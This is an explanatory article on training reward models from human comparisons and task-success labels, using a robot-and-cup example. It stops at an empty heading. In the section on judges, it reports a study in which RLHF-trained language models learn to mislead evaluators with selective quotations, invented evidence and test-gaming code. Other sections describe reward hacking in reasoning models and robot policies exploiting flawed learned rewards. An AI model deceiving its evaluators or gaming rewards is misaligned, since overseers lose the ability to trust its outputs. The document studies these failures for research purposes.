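# Training reward models on human preferences together with task success and failure

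## Comparisons, success labels and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the score. For most other tasks, somebody has to write a scoring rule, which is hard to do for a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer. A common alternative is to learn the score from people. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. After training on enough of these choices, a second program, the reward model, can score new behaviour in the person's place.

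Many of the same tasks also have a clear result, such as whether the cup is in the cupboard or whether the code passes its tests. This result is often easy to record, but a reward model trained only on comparisons never receives it. Some researchers add it to the reward model's training, some use it as a separate reward, and some spread it back over the steps that led to it.

### A robot, a cup and a cupboard

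Take a robot arm whose job is to put a cup in a cupboard. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the next action from what the cameras and joint sensors register; strictly, the policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One attempt at the job leaves a *trajectory*, the full record of that attempt as a sequence of situations and actions. If every step earns a reward, the sum over the whole trajectory is the *return*, and training looks for a policy whose average return is as high as possible. (Many researchers also shrink late rewards by a discount factor, which the cup example can do without.)

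A *reward model* is a trained function that scores behaviour and is used in place of a hand-written reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for the designer's intended objective. The policy learns only from the proxy, so errors in the reward model can make the robot behave wrongly.

Suppose the robot has made four attempts, and that only two things about an attempt matter: whether the motion was smooth and whether the cup ended up in the cupboard. Each is 0 or 1, and the return is

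w_m × smoothness + w_s × success

where w_m is the weight on the manner of moving and w_s the weight on success.

| Trajectory | Smoothness | Success | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: smooth, succeeds | 1 | 1 | w_m + w_s |
| B: jerky, succeeds | 0 | 1 | w_s |
| C: smooth, fails | 1 | 0 | w_m |
| D: jerky, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the reward here means finding two numbers, w_s and w_m. Someone who wants the cup put away will want w_s to be greater than w_m, so that the jerky success B scores higher than the smooth failure C. A real reward model is usually a neural network with many parameters and no input labeled "success". It has to learn to recognize success from video or text, and it may not manage to.

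### The preference-based training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop that much later work follows. Three processes feed one another:

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the reward model's scores.
2. Software cuts pairs of short clips out of those trajectories and shows each pair to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or declares the pair impossible to compare (such pairs drop out of the data).
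3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the policy goes on training against the new version.

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a policy on a reward learned from comparisons between clips of behavior. Collecting new comparisons throughout training matters because a changing policy keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip showed. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all the comparisons at the start, using a program that generated them from the true game score. In the video game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

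*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses whole trajectories instead of clips. The method pairs each new trajectory with some randomly chosen earlier ones, then rebuilds the reward model from scratch on the enlarged set.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the preference loss

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance of preferring one item is its share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, and the chance comes to depend only on the difference between the scores:

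P(X ≻ Y) = exp(R(X)) / (exp(R(X)) + exp(R(Y))) = σ(R(X) − R(Y))

Here X ≻ Y means that the judge prefers X to Y, the return R(X) is the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of X, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. As in chess ratings, the probability depends on the difference between the two returns, so equal returns give a probability of one half. With w_m = 1 and w_s = 2, the jerky success B has a return of 2 and the smooth failure C has a return of 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer B to C about 73% of the time. A's return exceeds D's by 3, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to D about 95% of the time.

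The *preference loss* measures how badly those predictions miss the recorded choices. Let μ be 1 if the person chose X, 0 if the person chose Y and one half for a tie. The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [ μ log P(X ≻ Y) + (1 − μ) log P(Y ≻ X) ]

If the person picks B over C, that comparison adds −log 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss. If the person picks C, it adds about 1.31, and training will shift the two weights to make that choice more probable under the model.

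People also sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that an answer is random. Bewley and colleagues divide the score difference by a temperature, and a higher temperature represents a judge whose choices are closer to random.

The formula uses only differences between returns, so adding 10 to the return of every cup trajectory changes none of its predictions. This is why Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify only reward differences.

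### Outcome labels, verifiers and sparse rewards

An *outcome label* records whether a whole trajectory succeeded or failed. In the cup example, it is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The label can come from a person or from a *verifier*, which is a program, test or checker that produces labels without a person judging each case. A weight sensor under the cupboard shelf would work as a verifier for the cup, and unit tests serve as verifiers for code.

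The simplest way to train on outcome labels is a *sparse reward*, which is positive only when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Yu and colleagues call it extremely sparse and inefficient for training, since the policy gets no feedback until it reaches the goal. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses a variant that also counts time. It labels each attempt a success or a failure and derives every reward from that label: −1 for each step along the way, 0 at the end of a success, and a large negative number at the end of a failure. The return of a successful attempt is then minus the number of steps it took.

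One of their tasks is making a double espresso on a commercial machine, with a limit of 200 seconds. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so a single label may have to cover 10,000 commands. Working out which steps caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*. If the robot drops the cup, the label is 0 whether the grip was weak at the start or the release was clumsy at the end. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the difficulty similarly for tasks that need hundreds or thousands of actions.

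### What each kind of data costs

Every comparison takes a person's time. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers put the cost of 5,000 comparisons at about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing at about $25. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

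Those prices hold only for short clips. The same experiments showed that, beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grows roughly in proportion to its length. Comparing two 200-second espresso attempts would take more than six minutes of watching at normal speed. People's preferences over long trajectories are also hard to elicit reliably, which is why *PAWS* (2026) keeps to short segments of fixed length. Comparisons are still worth collecting because numerical ratings, the obvious alternative, are worse in some respects. Bewley and colleagues cite psychological findings that people find relative judgements easier and make them more consistently, partly because they needn't keep a fixed scale in mind.

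An outcome label may come from a sensor, a unit test or one click at the end of an attempt, but somebody still has to define success. In one of Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding tests, success meant a correct fold, with the collar facing up, within 200 seconds. Each outcome label also requires its own complete attempt, whereas comparisons can reuse old footage. Four cup trajectories yield four outcome labels but six possible pairs to compare.

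Outcome labels can also produce comparisons. If every success counts as better than every failure, four of the six cup pairs can be labelled without anybody watching a video. In many experiments, the "preferences" come from a program that applies this kind of rule or from a hidden true reward, and they are less noisy than human ones. Christiano and colleagues tested both human and computed comparisons on simulated robots. The human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the computed ones to equally efficient, except in teaching a four-legged robot to walk, where they worked better, apparently because the raters had been instructed to favour an upright posture.

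### From 2017 to current use

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues deliberately withheld information about success. Simulated robot tasks often end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the researchers found that these endings reveal something about the task even when the reward is hidden. They removed these endings so that the policy could learn only from comparisons. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Results were worse on Atari games. In Qbert, 5,500 human comparisons were not enough for the policy to get past the first level.

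Developers then applied the method to language models. In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, a model first learns to imitate human-written answers, a reward model learns from comparisons between the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, this way. For mathematics and code, developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains directly on a verifier's score of 0 or 1. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. A verifier is less noisy than a human judge, but correct answers may be rare on hard problems, and the verifier's score doesn't measure tone or safety.

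Robotics researchers now use both kinds of data and criticize both. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that on long tasks success labels provide too little signal, while a single better-or-worse judgement combines several kinds of quality. Their annotators name their own standards, such as speed or carefulness, and compare trajectories on each. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms. It uses both progress labels, which are numbers that mark how far a task has advanced at each moment, and comparisons that required no extra human annotation.

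### What it means to regularise a reward model

Regularising a model means adding something to its training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues used the ordinary kind, a penalty on large parameters, which carries no information about the task. Alongside the preference loss, *PREDILECT* (2024) adds terms that do carry such information, pushing predicted reward up at moments that a person's written remarks single out as good and down at moments they single out as bad.

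Outcome data can play the same part, by narrowing the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons. Suppose the only cup comparisons on file are between A and D, and people choose A 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives w_m + w_s ≈ 3 and leaves the split open. Weights of w_m = 0 and w_s = 3 fit perfectly. So do w_m = 3 and w_s = 0, which would train a robot to move gracefully and leave the cup anywhere. Now add the outcome labels and require every success to outscore every failure. The jerky success B must beat the smooth failure C, so w_s must exceed w_m, and with a sum of 3 it must exceed 1.5. A good deal stays open even so. The labels don't establish that smoothness is worth anything, and a w_m of zero, or below, still passes. (In practice the requirement usually enters as an extra term in the loss, with a weight of its own.)

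Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If each of two data sources rules out some reward functions that the other allows, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone. However, most of the sources they examined seem to have similar ambiguities, at least within one fixed environment. Their results for comparisons also weaken the case for outcome labels. Unlimited comparisons between fragments of every kind, from a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, already determine the reward of every possible step, so an outcome label would presumably add nothing. The case for recording outcomes therefore depends on how far real comparisons fall short of that ideal, when there are only a few hundred or a few thousand clips and the judges may not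 have seen whether the cup went in.

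## What comparisons leave out about success

A reward model trained on comparisons can fail to reward success correctly in five ways. The preference loss depends only on score differences, so it misses errors that leave those differences unchanged. Short clips may end before the attempt succeeds or fails. The model may fit people's choices using a feature that merely accompanies success. It may predict every choice correctly and still reward the wrong step. Finally, people may misjudge which attempt succeeded. Outcome labels help with some of these problems more than others.

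### A constant added to every step

Suppose training has found a reward function that fits the comparisons, and add the same constant c to the reward of every step. If |X| is the number of steps in X, its return becomes

R′(X) = R(X) + c × |X|

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, which is now

R′(X) − R′(Y) = R(X) − R(Y) + c × (|X| − |Y|)

When two clips have equal length, the last term is zero, so c affects neither the predicted probabilities nor the preference loss, and no number of such comparisons can determine it. Equal lengths are a common choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) includes them in its definition of the data.

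But complete attempts differ in length, so adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change which attempt has the higher return. Suppose a 10-step success has a return of 3 and a 50-step failure has a return of 0. With c = 0.1, the success rises to 4 and the failure to 5, so a policy trained on the shifted reward does better by failing slowly than by succeeding quickly. Any c above 0.075 reverses the order, because the failure's 40 extra steps then add more than 3 points. A negative constant can make it better to give up early than to succeed slowly. With c = −0.1, a 50-step success with a return of 3 falls to −2, while a 5-step failure with a return of 0 falls only to −0.5.

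Knox and colleagues prove that if attempts of different lengths can start from the same situation, even unlimited comparisons that follow the summed reward may not identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. The ideal data in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues do not have this problem because they include comparisons between fragments of unequal length, even between a single step and an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so comparing it with a real step fixes the zero point of the reward. Nobody collects such comparisons from people, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the fragments have a minimum and a maximum length.

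Comparisons between complete attempts do nearly as well. The only change to the reward they leave open is potential shaping, which, without discounting, adds Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each step's reward. Φ can be any function of the situation that is zero at the end and has the same value in all starting situations. Over a complete attempt the intermediate terms cancel, so every return shifts by the same amount and the best policies remain the best. The constant c doesn't cancel when attempts vary in length, so comparisons between long and short attempts rule it out.

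This result holds only if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. How often people choose the worse of two attempts shows how close the two are, whereas an errorless judge reveals only their order. In the cup example, weights of w_m = 1 and w_s = 2 rank the four trajectories in the same order as w_m = 1 and w_s = 3. But suppose the robot can either move smoothly and succeed 60% of the time, or move jerkily and always succeed. The smooth policy scores higher under the first pair of weights (2.2 against 2), but the jerky one scores higher under the second (3 against 2.8). Programs that generate comparisons from a hidden reward are often errorless judges.

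The constant is harmless when every attempt runs for the same number of steps, as in a simulated walking task with a fixed time limit and no early endings. It also cancels out when a reward model gives a single score to a complete written answer. In other cases, someone has to set the zero point another way, such as by adding an outcome term to the loss.

### Clips that stop too early

Suppose now that all the clips come from the middle of the cup task, before the cup reaches the cupboard. Success is 0 in every clip, so the difference between two returns is w_m times the difference in smoothness, and the preference loss no longer depends on w_s. If people choose the smooth clip 73% of the time, w_m comes out at about 1. Only weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, still affects w_s, and it pulls w_s to 0.

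The finished model gives the smooth success A and the smooth failure C the same return, 1, and gives both jerky attempts 0. It predicts that people will prefer C to the jerky success B 73% of the time, although the cup never arrives in C. (A neural network has no separate w_s to shrink. Its score for an ending that it never saw depends on how it happens to extrapolate.)

On long tasks, randomly sampled clips are likely to miss the moment that decides whether an attempt succeeds. A two-second clip placed at random in a 200-second espresso attempt has about a 1% chance of containing any given moment. Of 1,000 random pairs of clips, about 20 would show the decisive moment of either attempt.

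All this assumes that judges score only what happens inside the clip, but they may well consider what would happen next. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One ends just before the car crashes into the wall, and in the other the car escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalised within the clip, so the summed reward is higher for the clip that ends before the crash. Most people would presumably prefer the one in which the car escapes.

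Their alternative is to assume that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have certain results, it is

regret(X) = V*(start) − [R(X) + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the highest return that any policy can still get from situation s. A higher V* at the end of the clip lowers the regret. With a sparse reward, R(X) is 0 for every clip that stops before the finish, and the usual model predicts a coin toss between a firm grip on the cup and a slipping one. A judge who goes by regret will choose the firm grip.

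Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a deterministic grid-world driving task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Using regret also led to policies that fitted people's interests better. So a clip from the middle of a task can carry some information about success, if the judge can foresee the result and the reward model accounts for that foresight. Judges without expertise may not recognise good play, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. And most reward models are still built on summed reward, so they treat a promising position as reward already earned.

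### Features that accompany success

Comparisons of complete attempts would include every ending. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used complete attempts at simulated tasks. A program labelled each pair using the task's true reward, which removed human error. In Reacher, one of the three main tasks, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

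The researchers produced attempts of varying quality by taking a well-trained policy and replacing from none to all of its actions with random ones. Pairing each of the 324 attempts with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
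|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The gap comes from the learned reward, not from poor training of the policy. In the feeding task, the learned reward gives the worse policy an average return of 277 and the better one 124, so reinforcement learning optimized the wrong objective. Feeding had a success rate of only 5.7% with 780 comparisons. More data improved that rate but hardly helped with scratching.

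The feeding policy failed because nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. On such attempts, the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which changes sign behind the head, is as good a guide as the absolute distance, and the network learned the signed one. The policy could then score higher by carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings. The policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any recording, so the small weight on speed added up to a large return.

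The experiment closest to the question of missing success information is a variant of the feeding task, in which Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model while the comparisons still depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant variables. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the reward model needed information about the food even though the policy did not.

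In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all these variables but didn't learn to combine them, even when the researchers gave it more data or more parameters. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. That input resembles an outcome label, but it marks moments within an attempt and enters the network as an observation instead of a training target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information about whether a scratch had occurred mattered, but weaker evidence that a label on whole attempts would have provided that information.

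Outcome labels on the same recordings might not have prevented the spoon's detour. Success in those attempts also correlates with the signed distance, so a network could fit the labels by the same shortcut. The data lacked an attempt with the spoon behind the head, marked as bad by either a comparison or an outcome label. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance, whereas the method of Christiano and colleagues, which collects comparisons during training, would sooner or later have shown such an attempt to a judge. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for reaching situations unlike those in the training data, but performance got worse.

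The failure isn't universal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one, and the researchers attributed the largest run's remaining weakness to policy training.

### Reward on the wrong step

A reward model can also predict every comparison correctly and still reward the wrong action. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can either gamble or take a safe action. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while the safe action always leads to a neutral state. A program uses the true reward to label four comparisons. The good state beats the neutral one twice, the good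 beats the bad once, and the neutral beats the bad once.

In these data, the gamble succeeds in three of the five times it appears. The Bradley–Terry model adds up the rewards of the steps, so part of the credit for a win goes to the decision to gamble. In all 500 training runs, the ordinary reward model got every comparison right, but in almost half of them it rated the gamble above the safe action. A robot that throws cups at the cupboard could get a good score in the same way if the comparisons happened to include most of its lucky throws.

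Hindsight Preference Learning makes the reward for a step depend on the next k steps as well, so that gambling earns credit only together with a win. To score a step afterwards, the method averages over the futures that might follow it:

r(s, a) = average of r(s, a | future) over the futures that follow action a in situation s

A generative model trained on a large set of unlabelled trajectories supplies these futures. Nine in ten of the gamble's futures are bad, so its average drops, and in the same test the method consistently rated the safe action higher. The unlabelled trajectories show how often each action leads to each result, information that the four comparisons lacked.

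The method did well but unevenly on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues tested it on a simulated hand that has to manipulate a pen, with comparisons from human annotators. Using recordings of human operators, it scored 70.9, against 14.1 for the ordinary reward model and 78.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. Imitating the preferred clips without a reward model scored 36.4. Every method stayed near zero on a hammering task, and the ordinary model scored higher than the method on one of four walking and hopping data sets, 69.5 to 64.1.

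These scores come from D4RL, a collection of recorded data on which earlier researchers got high returns even with incorrect rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore prefer Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They took random clips from another agent's training history and plotted the learned reward along each clip. When the task was to close a box, the reward was nearly flat, even at the moments that mattered.

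Their explanation is that the preference loss stops separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead, though its gradient only shrinks and never reaches zero. The gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is the lead, and this factor falls from 0.5 at a lead of 0 to about 0.05 at a lead of 3. With 100 comparisons, policies trained on the ordinary reward model closed the box 1.6% of the time but pulled a lever 98% of the time, so policies can learn an easy task even from a poor reward. Weighting each step by its similarity to a step in a single expert demonstration, which is among other things an example of success, raised box closing to 46.8%.

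Misplaced reward does further damage when the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Many algorithms for this setting can join the start of one recorded attempt to the end of another (stitching). Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give an example in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The recorded attempts follow the state sequences 1→3→5, 1→4→6 and 2→4→5, and the best route from state 1 is 1→3→5. But if the reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of its true reward of 2, the stitched route 1→4→5 scores higher, even though no recorded attempt took it.

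The remedy ties the policy to the returns of attempts that actually occurred. One part of the training loss imitates recorded actions, taking into account the return that followed them. Another part favours actions with a high estimated value, and its weight grows from zero during training. The policy therefore learns the good recorded routes first and later learns to stitch parts of them together. However, the returns are still sums of learned rewards, and the method uses no outcome labels. It limits the harm from overestimating occasional steps, but if the reward model misses success altogether, the method will too.

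### Judges who get the result wrong

So far the judge has always known what happened. With long texts and programs, people can read the whole answer and still not know whether it is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the consequences on two small language models of about seven billion parameters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

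One model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people from a freelancing site had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each program. The researchers determined correctness more slowly, using several readers without a time limit for the questions and an average of 34 unit tests for each programming problem.

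| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on general comparisons between chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs; two simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

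Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward model was trained on judgements of similar answers, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before the model was trained. The trained model supported its wrong answers with selective quotations or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests an evaluator would think of, but failed others.

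Only the first row of the table involves a reward model trained on comparisons, and in all three rows the evaluators judged single outputs instead of choosing between two. The programming reward was a weak verifier, chosen because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. It imitated them fairly well, since their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with passing the two easy tests and at only 0.49 with passing the full set. The percentages also depend on the time limits and on the models, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

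The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes by judges, and more comparisons average these out. They don't average out a consistent mistake, which looks the same as a preference in the data. For example, if a cup held in front of a cupboard looks from the camera as if it is inside, people will repeatedly choose those attempts, and the reward model will learn to reward how attempts look from the camera. A weight sensor under the shelf would help here, though verifiers make consistent mistakes too.

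### When comparisons already contain success

Defenders of comparisons can fairly argue that most of these failures come from collecting comparisons badly. If a judge sees two complete attempts and knows how each one ended, the choice will already take success into account. In the cup example, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model with w_m = 1 and w_s = 2 prefers the jerky success B to the jerky failure D 88% of the time. That percentage determines w_s, and the choices between A and B determine w_m. An outcome label for B would add nothing, and it would be less informative than the comparisons because it cannot show how much success is worth relative to smoothness.

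The theory supports this answer. In the result of Skalse and colleagues, unlimited comparisons between complete attempts leave only one ambiguity in the reward that matters, potential shaping, and it doesn't change which policies are best. It also stops mattering whether people judge by regret or by summed reward. As Knox and colleagues note, the two models make the same predictions if both attempts start in the same situation and run to the end, and if the result of each action is certain. When language models are trained, the judge usually compares complete answers to the same prompt, so neither the constant nor the missing ending is a problem, and the main worry is that the judge will misjudge the answers.

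People can also learn to compare clips by a different standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people the summed reward or the regret of each clip and trained others to follow one of these standards. Both groups conformed closely to the standard they received. Rewording the question had weaker effects. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, perhaps because it tired people out. Showing people the numbers requires already knowing the reward function, which preference learning is supposed to find.

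A sensor is enough to show the judge whether the cup went in. The outcome has then been recorded, and it reaches the reward model through the judge, provided the judge is willing to go by results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a driving game in which tunnels lead to random exits and one exit means hitting a sheep. Someone who judges by the quality of decisions may prefer a sensible drive to a reckless one that happened to turn out well.

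Even an informed judge's comparison gives direct evidence about success only when one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a random pair has different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs at p = 0.5, but 18% at p = 0.1 and under 10% at p = 0.95. Near the beginning of training, when most attempts fail, and near the end, when most succeed, most comparisons are therefore about how the attempts were carried out. Someone who knows the outcomes can choose pairs to correct for this, but that requires a record of the outcomes as well as the comparisons.

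The experiments of Tien and colleagues are the hardest for a defender of comparisons to explain. They used complete attempts, a judge who never erred, a wide mixture of good and bad behaviour, and tens of thousands of pairs. The comparisons reflected success by any reasonable standard, yet the itch-scratching robot succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Unlimited comparisons would have included the strange attempts its policy later discovered, but the 52,326 pairs, drawn from 324 recordings, did not.

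## What a success label leaves out

Labelling the itch-scratching robot's attempts as successes or failures would have exposed the problem at once, because almost all of them failed. But a policy that nearly always fails can learn very little from such labels.

### Success is rare on long tasks

Suppose a task takes n decisions, each is right with probability 0.8 regardless of the earlier ones, and one wrong decision makes the attempt fail. The chance of success is then 0.8^n. That is about 11% for 10 decisions and about 0.12% for 30, or one success in roughly 800 attempts. If each attempt takes 200 seconds, the time limit in the espresso task, a robot would need an average of 45 hours to reach its first success on the 30-decision task.

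Small improvements are also hard to detect. If practice raises the chance of a right decision at each step from 0.8 to 0.82, the 30-step task succeeds 0.26% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, that means two or three successes instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck.

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer fails or every answer succeeds, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With eight answers per group, all of them fail 99% of the time at a success rate of 0.12%, and all of them succeed two-thirds of the time at a success rate of 95%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, notes that such groups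 are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

The calculation underestimates success on real tasks, because a robot can pick up a cup it has dropped and a language model can correct an earlier line. Training also usually starts from a policy that has already imitated people. If each decision is right 98% of the time, the 30-step task succeeds 55% of the time. Where success stays rare, developers need either a better starting policy or a reward that arrives before the end. Methods that spread the final result over the steps are meant to provide that earlier reward.

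### One label for very different attempts

The smooth success A and the jerky success B both have the label 1, so training a policy only on outcome labels does not favour A over B. Likewise, dropping the cup just short of the shelf gets the same label, 0, as never touching it. Physical Intelligence's reward of −1 per step separates fast successes from slow ones, but it does not measure smoothness and will favour jerky movements if they are faster.

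Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, deal with a similar problem in medical multiple-choice questions. Their language model has to reason in a marked section and then choose an option. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on correct answers sometimes wrote only the answer in the reasoning section or put their reasoning somewhere else. Tarek and Beheshti therefore use the reward

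R_total = w_b × R_binary − w_a × P_answer − w_s × P_structural

where R_binary is mainly a reward for the right option in the right format and the w's are weights. P_answer applies when the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section. They report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy. However, both penalties target faults that people had already noticed, and false reasoning in the right place costs the model nothing.

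### Accidental success

An attempt can also succeed by luck. In an example from *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019), the policy has to write a short program that finds which nation won the most silver medals in a medal table. The USA has the most silver medals, the most gold medals and the top rank, so programs that look up any of the three return "USA" and earn a reward of 1. Only the program that looks up silver medals will work reliably on other tables.

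The researchers didn't have correct programs to learn from, only correct answers. They therefore learned an extra reward that ranks the successful programs:

R_φ(program) = φ · f(program, question) × R(program)

R is the outcome label, so failures still earn 0. The vector f holds features such as the program's length and how many of the names in the question appear in it, and φ holds their weights. The method, Meta Reward-Learning (MeRL), sets φ by how well the policy does on questions held back from training. Each round has four steps:

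1. The policy writes programs for some training questions and some held-back questions, and the software stores those that return the right answer.
2. The policy takes one training step on the stored programs for the training questions, with R_φ as the reward.
3. The software measures how probable the updated policy makes the stored programs for the held-back questions. This measurement uses only the plain outcome label.
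4. The software changes φ in the direction that would have made the result of step 3 higher.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. If θ′ stands for the policy's parameters after step 2, then

gradient of held-back score with respect to φ = (gradient with respect to θ′) × (gradient of θ′ with respect to φ)

A policy that has learned to count gold medals will do badly on tables where different countries lead in gold and silver. Weights that favoured the gold program therefore lower the score on the held-back questions, and training moves away from them. Programs can get held-back questions right by luck too, but a shortcut that works on one table often fails on the next.

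A maze experiment measured how much harm accidental successes do. Each maze had 49 squares and 14 deadly traps. The policy couldn't see the maze and received only a written list of moves for a safe route to the goal. The researchers supplied successful routes in advance so the policy didn't have to find any. In some runs, they added accidental successes, which were routes that reached the goal without following the instructions. They used 240 mazes for training, another 60 to set the reward, and 300 new ones for the test.

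| Routes and reward used in training | Success on held-back mazes | Success on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed routes only | 95.7% | 92.6% |
| Accidental routes added, outcome label only | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Accidental routes added, MeRL reward | 83.0% | 74.5% |

All the policies solved nearly every training maze, so the training results did not show that accidental routes lowered performance on new mazes by about 23 points. The learned reward recovered fewer than five of those points. It recovered twice as much on the 60 held-back mazes, presumably because it had partly fitted them.

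On two collections of questions about tables, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 44.1% and from 72.4% to 74.8%, the best results at the time for systems trained only on answers. The learned reward accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points gained on the first collection and 0.6 of the 2.4 points gained on the second. The rest came from a wider search for successful programs before the main training. MeRL is now mainly of historical interest, but it judged a reward by whether the trained policy succeeds on new tasks, and that test still applies.

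Accidental success persists in newer language models. In *FAPO* (2025), a language model checked the reasoning behind other models' correct answers and judged it unreliable in 20% to 40% of cases. During one training run, accuracy rose steadily while this share stayed near 30%. These answers also helped the model improve quickly early on, so discarding them all from the start might slow learning. Accidental success is especially likely on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options gets 62.5% right, and one in five of its correct answers is a guess. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a project to train a medical reasoning model, encountered this problem with a reward that was the same however the model reached the right letter.

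### Where outcome labels come from

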